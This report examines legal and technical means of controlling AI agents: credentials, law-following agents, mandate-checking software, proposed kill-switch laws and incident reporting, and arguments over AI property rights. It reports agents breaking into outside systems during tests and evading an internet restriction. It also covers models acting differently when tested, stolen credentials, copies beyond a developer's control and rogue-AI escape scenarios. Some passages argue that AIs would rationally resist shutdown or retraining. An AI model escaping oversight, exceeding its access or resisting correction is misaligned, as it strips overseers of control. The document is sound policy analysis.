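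Revoking an agent's credential takes effect immediately only at businesses that know about the revocation. Blycha and colleagues point out that others may accept the credential until it expires. If that happens at 11:00, an agent taking five actions a minute, roughly the average on the first day of the Hugging Face attack, could take another 275 before then. The owner may also have to honour some of the resulting deals. Under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to people who deal with it in good faith before they learn that its authority has ended.

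Parts of this system already exist. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to a user's account. But Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token works for a single service and cannot link an agent's actions on different sites. Microsoft sells an identity system for companies' agents, and NVIDIA says its new safety platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its assigned environment. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no technical standard covers the whole process by which people delegate authority to agents.

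According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks block outside agents from their customers' accounts for now, partly because they have no agreed way to check what a customer authorised.

A certificate's reliability also depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. The study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

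### Agents that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would benefit the people the agents work for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they base this on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so an accountant, for example, cannot excuse fraud by saying the client asked for it.

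Suppose a start-up founder asks an agent to write a pitch for investors that claims 10,000 paying customers. The agent checks the company's records and finds only 1,000. It recognises that the claim could be fraud, refuses to include it, and offers to write the pitch with the correct number. The false claim never reaches investors, so no regulator has to detect it.

Developers already train models to follow written rules. In a method OpenAI published in 2024, a model learns to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before it answers. But these are company rules, not laws. Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 did not include obeying the law among its "hard constraints".

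Kolt also reports that researchers have tested whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive advertisements or infringe copyright. Telling an agent explicitly to obey the relevant law sometimes improved its behaviour. But he cites unpublished projects held by his own lab and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Good test results might also be misleading. Models can often tell when researchers are testing them and may behave differently when they think the situation is real. A very capable agent might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people cannot detect.

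An agent could also obey every law and still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. The paper also notes that many legal rules depend on intent, which does not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. Kolt describes a scenario from Bruce Schneier in which someone gives an AI system the world's financial data and laws and tells it to make as much money as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some of which people might never understand.

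### Checking each act in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose using software separate from the agent to check its acts. The agent's owner would first enter it in an independent public register, which links it to a legally responsible person. The owner would then write a mandate, partly in ordinary language and partly in code, setting out what the agent may do. Before each act with legal consequences, the software compares the act with the mandate and any relevant contracts. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to another system that has the necessary information.

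In their example, Alice is a bank's payment agent, and Bob is an agent that manages money for one of the bank's corporate customers. I have added the amounts. Suppose the credit agreement lets the customer borrow up to $1 million, and Alice's mandate lets her make single payments of up to $50,000. Bob asks for $40,000, and Alice's software allows it. He then asks for $80,000, which is within the credit agreement but above Alice's limit, so the software sends the request to a bank employee. If a payment would take the customer's debt above $1 million, the software denies it. If the software doesn't have the current debt figure, it forwards the question to the system that does.

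Both companies keep a record of each decision. Either can revoke its own agent's authority, and the other company's software will stop dealing with that agent once it receives notice of the revocation.

The proposal's main advantage over a law-following agent is that separate software, which the agent doesn't control, checks the agent's actions. An agent that has learned to hide its violations would still have to get a payment past that software. Blycha and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, since an agent that tries to obey the law gives the software fewer acts to block.

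Nobody has published evidence that the complete system works. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues were running simulations on a supercomputer to compare it with existing controls, but had no results to report. They had not finished specifying how agents from different companies would present their authority to each other. They also say their claims that the system prevents certain failures "by construction" still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks.

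The closest evidence comes from a simpler tool at Flinders University in Australia. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino placed fixed rules between users and four leading AI models that answered questions about public services. The tool required the models to use and cite approved sources, and it declined risky questions or sent them to a person. Across about 12,600 scored answers, it improved every model. In an earlier study of ten models, a similar tool narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. A small open-weight model with the tool also judged when to refuse more accurately than any of the leading models without it.

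These results support the idea that rules outside a model can make its behaviour more consistent. But the models only gave single answers and did not take actions. In the earlier study, AI models also wrote and checked the test questions. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude agents from their recommendations.

### Does punishing the owner change the agent?

Blycha and colleagues think such checks are necessary because legal punishment falls on the owner, not the agent. They conclude that a sanction after the event "has no demonstrated effect on the AI agent's next act."

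This is plausible as a claim about the agent's very next act. If a court fines a company and nobody changes the software, the agent will probably behave the same way the next day. But the company can retrain the agent, restrict its access or replace it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling gave the airline a reason to correct or remove the chatbot.

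How much the agent does before its owner acts matters more. If the owner waited a week, an agent taking five actions a minute would perform about 50,000 more actions. A fine might therefore fail to prevent those actions but still prevent millions of later ones.

The proposal also relies on owners to study the record of blocked and escalated acts and use it to improve the mandate. The prospect of liability gives them a reason to do so. Blycha and colleagues' claim is strongest when no owner can respond, for instance because the owner is bankrupt or doesn't know that an agent has copied itself.

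### Rules that need judgment

Software can easily check whether a payment exceeds $50,000, but it has more trouble deciding whether an advertisement is misleading or a precaution is reasonable. Even judges disagree about how old laws apply to agents, as the trial and appeals courts did over Perplexity's shopping agent. Before the appeals court ruled, an agent designed to follow the law would have had to choose which of the two interpretations to follow.

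Blycha and colleagues let the parties keep some broad legal standards in ordinary language instead of code and attach precise rules that make violations less likely. In their example, a duty to act "as a good agent" comes with a rule that the agent must ask for instructions five times a day before buying cinema tickets. A person or an AI model can also judge whether an act meets the broad standard, and a court can decide later if the parties disagree.

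This is a sensible division, but it leaves gaps. A spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices. Sending doubtful cases to people also brings back the human bottleneck. Suppose a bank's agents make a million payments a day and the software escalates 1 percent of them. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. Tired reviewers may start approving everything. Blycha and colleagues would record who approved each act, which helps to assign blame but does not ensure that the person thought about it.

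### Mistakes at machine speed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far a mistake can spread when a government automates enforcement. From 2015, the government compared welfare payments with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total, so the software spread that total evenly over the year.

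Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread the income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and would then calculate a debt the person did not owe.

The welfare agency made about 20,000 of these checks a year before it automated them, and about 20,000 a week in 2016. People had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each.

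The software did the arithmetic correctly, but the government had no legal basis for the method and took more than four years to admit it. The slow legal process therefore also harmed people who needed protection from automated enforcement.

Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of what happens without adequate legal control. Their software's records would make it easier to find every decision that relied on a faulty rule. But if an official mandate had contained Robodebt's averaging rule, the software would still have applied it. They accept that a poorly drafted mandate could cause more harm than it prevents.

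Automated enforcement would be safer if it could only impose short pauses that expired unless a person renewed them. A mistaken one-day hold on a payment usually does less harm than a false debt. Independent reviewers could also check the first few hundred cases before the software handled thousands more. Such reviewers might have found the problem with Robodebt while it affected far fewer people, though neither precaution would have made the scheme lawful.

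### Turning enforcement against a rival

A delivery company might try to get a rival's agent switched off by stealing the agent's ID and using it to send fraudulent orders. Shops that automatically share warnings about bad agents could then all block the rival within minutes. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could steal IDs, or use them to find valuable agents and trick those agents into misbehaving.

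Attackers can also target the rules themselves. According to Blycha and colleagues, Kereopa-Yorke's team found that one version of their tool trusted every document on its approved list, which made it more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those documents than a model searching without the tool. Adding an extra integrity check and one more required field in the answer fixed the problem in the affected cases.

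Requiring two separate approvals for serious measures would make such attacks harder. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander who wanted to mobilise 50 or more armoured soldiers had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's half, except when beacon fires signalled an emergency. An exception like that lets the system act quickly in an emergency, but it also gives an attacker a reason to fake one.

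### Perfect enforcement

Kolt argues that automatic enforcement would be a problem even if the software made no mistakes. Governments currently detect and punish only some violations because they have limited staff and information. AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, so that people would be penalised for even the smallest offence. Kolt thinks this would make it much harder to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience. People who wanted to challenge a law might also be penalised before a court could hear them.

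The proposals described here would restrict agents rather than people, but if people come to rely on agents to travel, publish and spend money, restricting an agent would also restrict its owner. Automatic obedience could also prevent test cases. If Perplexity had built its shopping agent to refuse anything a judge might consider unlawful, the company might never have launched it, and the appeals court would have had no dispute to settle.

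Kolt also asks who would control enforcement. An AI company could direct its agents to ignore violations that benefit its business, and an authoritarian government could use agents to suppress dissent. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might enforce the law in ways nobody had chosen.

Blycha and colleagues want the register to be independent of the companies that build and run agents, so that no company judges its own conduct. This guards against abuse by companies better than abuse by governments. A government that could remove any agent from the register could shut a critic out of much of the economy. Limiting automatic enforcement to a short list of serious, clearly defined acts, with a quick appeal to a human judge, would reduce this danger, but many smaller violations would still go unpunished.

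### Agents that never registered

None of these designs can compel an agent that was never part of the system. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the ID and the outside checks, and may be able to retrain the model so it no longer refuses to break the law. Blycha and colleagues say their system could govern an unregistered copy only when a participant refused to deal with that copy.

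Refusal could still be useful. An agent with no valid ID might be unable to open a bank account or rent a computer, which would slow its growth and limit how much it could gain. The effect depends on how many businesses take part. If an agent tried 20 cloud providers and each had an independent 95 percent chance of refusing it, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would accept it.

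The agent might also pretend to be a person. Chan and colleagues note that the puzzles websites use to distinguish people from software tend to be unreliable. A website could look for users who act faster than a human could, but an agent can slow down to avoid attention, though it would then lose some of the advantage of its speed.

Stolen credentials are a harder problem. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that agents got into other organisations' computer systems by means including impersonation and stolen credentials. A system that checked only whether a credential was valid would let in an agent using a stolen one. Special hardware can tie a credential to one device and make it difficult to copy, but this doesn't help if an agent has hijacked the device.

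Automatic enforcement therefore works best on agents whose owners want to do business openly, and on agents that need something from those businesses. An agent that runs on hijacked computers and pays with stolen cryptocurrency may not need a bank's approval or a valid ID. To stop it, someone would have to find those computers and disconnect them.

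## Could a government order an AI system shut down in time?

A US government order has already led a company to take two AI models offline in less than a day. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, a personal blog post, says both models were offline by midnight, without a hearing or a court order.

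After learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, officials used export-control law, which normally governs what leaves the country. They lifted the controls later in June. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had shown enormous power over advanced AI but had no coherent rules for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

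A government can therefore authorise a shutdown and have it carried out within hours if officials know which company to contact and the company obeys. But this case was easy because the models ran on computers that Anthropic could control, and they were only three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to replace such improvisation with an explicit power. On 23 July, they introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue a shutdown order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

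The bill covers companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It applies only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. These companies would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. CISA would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

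A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

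If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, which could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company must also preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed.

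The table below applies the bill's deadlines to the Hugging Face attack. It assumes that the bill was in force and covered the attack, that OpenAI became aware of the incident on 19 July, and that the Secretary issued an order on the day the report was due.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports the incident | 15 days after becoming aware | 3 August |
| Officials consult and decide | No limit | 3 August (assumed) |
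| OpenAI asks for reconsideration | 48 hours after the order | 5 August |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request | 10 August |
| OpenAI asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order | 2 October |

The attack lasted about two and a half days and ended on 13 July, three weeks before the report would have been due. The Secretary could have acted without a written report, after a telephone call on 19 July, but by that evening OpenAI had begun stopping the tests itself.

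A report about the earlier warnings could have been more useful. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. With a three-day deadline, officials would have had the report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

The appeal steps would not slow the response, because a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal.

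A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard, so it would pay only after the event. Defying an order on each of the three calendar days of the July attack would have cost at most $60 million. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would bring back the delays of an ordinary court case.

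### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The bill might not have applied to the attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test. It also covers systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI had not released the prototype it blames for most of the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised both problems.

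A government lawyer could reply that the test legally ended when the agents left it. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that this phrase covered the whole exercise. The rule about systems offered to others is also unclear on whether a company's other models count. OpenAI earned far more than $500 million from its products, but perhaps nothing from the prototype.

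The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day the attack ended and three days before Hugging Face announced it, so its drafters could not have had the attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion. They could fix the exclusion by covering any incident that starts in a test and reaches someone else's computers. CISA could not easily fix it alone, because the bill lets the agency update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of covered incidents.

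The emergency power also applies only after an incident has "occurred". The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce act earlier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would cover an unreleased prototype, but it might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because officials would have had to foresee a catastrophe from agents that were looking for test answers.

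### Where the bills stand

Congress had reached no clear consensus on what to include in AI legislation by 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, listed 11 cosponsors for H.R. 9917 by early October, including two Republicans. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill does not pass by then, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

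His chances may improve in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both chambers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need either President Trump's agreement or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted measures that he thinks could hold the industry back.

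Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch. On 16 September Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill does not appear to have moved since.

Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop ways for organisations to find agents on their networks, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that they had introduced the bill and that its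 standards would also cover shutting agents down. In mid-November Crowell & Moring still listed it as a proposal. Of the three bills, this one does most for detection and attribution, which took longer than OpenAI's shutdown in July, but its standards would protect only the organisations that apply them.

### How soon must companies report?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The table shows the deadlines for a first report, counted from OpenAI's alert on 19 July as if each rule had applied to the attack.

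| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 3 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 22 July |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 24 July |
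| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days | 3 August |

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

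OpenAI made its part in the attack public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A 72-hour rule would have made more difference in the Australian Medicare case, which OpenAI took at least ten days to report.

California's rule may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a company can reasonably decide that it has nothing to report, a short deadline is of little use.

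All these periods also begin when the company learns of the incident or decides that it has happened, so they cannot shorten the days or weeks before anyone notices. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, says voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. According to the institute, she wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, more government knowledge of how companies use AI internally, and an official response prepared before the next major incident. Knowledge of internal use could help most with detection, provided officials have time to read the information they receive.

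### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

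The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, although it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding promises instead of a restriction. If the Commission had opened a case on Monday 13 July and followed the normal procedure, OpenAI would have had until about 27 July to respond. Under the urgent procedure, the timing would depend mainly on how quickly officials could gather evidence and agree on what to do.

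These powers were designed for products. A developer ordered to remove a model from the European market could still run it in a laboratory in California, and the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's prototype, which was not yet on sale, might therefore have escaped the EU's strongest power for much the same reason that it might have escaped Lieu's bill. The code of practice covers risk management throughout a model's development, but it is voluntary.

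### Copies that the developer does not control

Under all of these laws, orders go to a company, which can carry them out only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Even then, the company may overlook a version of the model, as OpenAI did in July.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that "there's no actual red button that can shut off AI" because powerful systems run across many computers. Companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers do not know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them.

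The developer of a stolen or published model cannot switch off the copies. An industry contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a kill switch "assumes a central point of control" that does not exist once people have copied a model's weights. The contributor prefers independent auditors who monitor systems as they run and have the power to enforce their findings. These auditors could catch problems before a model leaves its developer's control, but they would have no more access than the developer to a copy on a stranger's computer.

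H.R. 9917 does little about such copies. It directs CISA to consider how companies make their weights available, but its emergency orders apply only to companies that meet the revenue test. A small cloud provider hosting a stolen copy would probably not be covered, so officials would need one of the slower orders or warrants described earlier.

RAND, an American research organisation, published two studies in 2025 on what governments could do if developers lost control of an AI system. The first, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, is mainly about preparation. It found that governments and developers had no shared definition of loss of control and no agreed warning signs that would trigger a response. It recommended settling these in advance, along with who should contact whom and how to contain a dangerous system. These steps cost little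 compared with the harm they might prevent, but they depend on companies sharing information that could embarrass them or help competitors.

In the second study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer considered what could be done about a system that had already spread around the world. He examined three extreme options:

- **Shutting down the internet.** This could stop copies from communicating, but nobody has central control of the internet, and responders would lose it too. Copies could also keep running on machines that were cut off.
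- **Destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage computers and power grids over a wide area. It could also cause mass deaths from the loss of electricity, and another nuclear power might mistake it for an attack.
- **Releasing other AI software.** Specialised programs could hunt for the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. They might fail against a more capable system or get out of control themselves.

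Vermeer doubted that any of these would work reliably, and he called for more research and planning. Each would also do so much damage that a government would hesitate to use it until it was certain of the danger, and by then the rogue AI might be entrenched. An order to the developer would do far less damage, but it has to arrive before the model has spread.

### How fast have companies paused on their own?

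OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 without a government order. OpenAI stopped all training and use of its prototype on 25 July, six days after the 19 July alert. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training for its latest models, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped again after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

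Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. If the first break-in happened in April, at least three months passed before the public heard about it.

Once the companies recognised a problem, they generally acted within days. California took 119 days to ask a court for an order after it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Companies can stop a system on suspicion, without proving anything to a judge, and they know which computers to switch off.

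But each company also decided how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI was probably too optimistic about when it was safe to resume work after its August pause, since it needed a second, broader pause less than a month after the first ended. Each week of a pause also costs a company more if a competitor carries on. In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump on auditors and internal checks, but as the Associated Press notes, it is voluntary.

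### Who should hold the switch?

Kennedy and Lieu both want companies to build a kill switch. Kennedy would let the company decide when to use it, while Lieu would let the government overrule a company that keeps its system running. Lieu says in Roll Call that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

Kennedy's approach is probably faster when the company wants to stop, and it gives officials no new power to abuse. But it does nothing about a company that notices a danger and decides to continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Lieu's approach addresses that case, but officials must first find out about the danger.

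Paul objected to requiring the switch at all. He worried that an open-ended rule would extend to ordinary uses of AI, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill partly address this concern, since a hospital's own prescription software would not meet them. But the hospital might still lose that software if it depended on a large model that the government shut down.

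TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses generally. H.R. 9917 addresses it by requiring CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. An earlier version would help only if it did not have the same fault. A backup from a different developer would be safer, but a business would have to pay for it and test it before the emergency.

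The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would itself cause a disaster. A switch that can turn off services used by millions of people would attract hostile governments and criminals. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, though each approval takes time. The risk also has to be weighed against that of leaving a harmful system running, and developers already need some way to turn off their own models.

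Governments might also misuse the power against companies they dislike. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after a dispute with the company, and a federal judge found that this was probably illegal retaliation for its speech. An official with a similar motive could describe an ordinary fault as a loss of control. Under H.R. 9917, that official would have to consult two others, report to Congress and defend the order in the appeals court. But the order would have no expiry date, so the company would have to obey it until the court suspended it or the Secretary withdrew it.

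*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that lawmakers have not made clear who would decide to shut down an AI system, what exactly would be switched off, or when a shutdown would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would decide. But it defines loss of control so broadly that the term could cover a trivial mistake, which leaves the question of when a shutdown is justified largely to the Secretary's judgement.

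One compromise would require companies to stop a system as soon as they detected specified warning signs, and let officials order a stop if the companies failed to do so. The order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, like a restraining order made without notice. This would keep the first response fast while limiting the harm from a bad decision.

Any of these arrangements would need enough qualified staff. Gottheimer urged Congress in November to make sure CISA has the people, technology and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A shutdown power would add to that work and require experts at all hours. For example, OpenAI's agents first took internal information from Hugging Face at 12:38 a.m. on a Saturday, Washington time.

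## Does the speed gap defeat the argument that law would restrain AI?

Slow courts are a serious problem for anyone who expects the law to restrain AI systems by punishing them after a crime. They matter less if the law mainly works beforehand, by giving AI systems a reason to cooperate or making companies take precautions against them. If an AI system is too strong for anyone to coerce, faster courts would not help.

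### Why law might restrain AI

The economist Robin Hanson expects people to limit harm from AI systems in the same ways they limit harm from companies. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* illustrates his view with a household robot that sticks a knife in its owner instead of the dishwasher. The victim can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. According to the article, Hanson expects AI to progress through many small advances by many organisations. If so, no system would suddenly become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

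Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, applies a similar argument to robots far more capable than people. He compares living with them to moving abroad. Someone choosing a new country would care much more about whether the locals obeyed the law and made good trading partners than about whether they shared the newcomer's values. Once robots far surpass us, Hanson thinks, people will be more like retirees, who have no skills to sell but can live well on their savings if the locals respect their property. This depends on the robots using the same law with us as among themselves.

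In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's currently has a reason to hide its goals or escape, because the owner could shut it down or retrain it. If the system could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. Barnett is writing about systems that are still too weak to take over the world, and he would combine these freedoms with technical controls.

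Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with property would want to preserve the legal order that protects it. He uses Alaska as an example. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize its wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. AI systems that robbed humans would have the same fear about each other, so he expects them to respect human property even after human labour has become worthless.

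### Salib and Goldstein's model

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the argument as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack on it. The table gives the payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
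|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore always better for the AIs, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

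Salib and Goldstein then let the players trade. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court, either side could gain 5 by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. A court that punishes cheating reduces that gain to 2, which is less than the 3 each side gains from an honest deal.

A gain of 3 from a deal is tiny compared with 5,000, but an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001. At one deal a day, that would take about four and a half years.

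For this to work, AIs would also need the right to sue people who deliberately harmed them and the right to own property, since otherwise their owners could confiscate whatever they earned. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would be less reliable on its own. Humans would give something up by granting it and get nothing in return, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib asks, "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" The courts have to enforce only small deals, and the value of future deals is supposed to keep the peace.

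The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on patience. The model values a deal in ten years as much as one today, and Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more deals. But with enough impatience or risk, no number of deals is enough. If trade has a chance q of ending for good after each deal, its expected value is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06 percent. At one deal a day, that is about a 20 percent chance of trade ending within a year. If an AI thought humans were more likely than that to cancel its rights within a year, it would do better to attack first.

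Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. An AI that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AIs rights would help because it would show them that humans intend to cooperate. But legislatures are slow too, so Salib and Goldstein want the law in place before AI systems become dangerous.

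They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but everyone involved was human, and neither side could copy itself or think hundreds of times faster than the other.

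### Would AI systems respect our property?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument that law would restrain AI in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI might come to dominate the world and have no equals to make laws with. Even if there were many AIs, they could respect one another's property without respecting ours. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours still trade with him.

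Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to have ways of building trust that are unavailable to people. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them, so they could not take part in agreements made this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human institutions would not last once people were giving orders to machines much faster and more intelligent than themselves. They compare the situation to a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody can predict when the human residents will stop obeying or what government will replace the mice, but the arrangement is plainly unstable.

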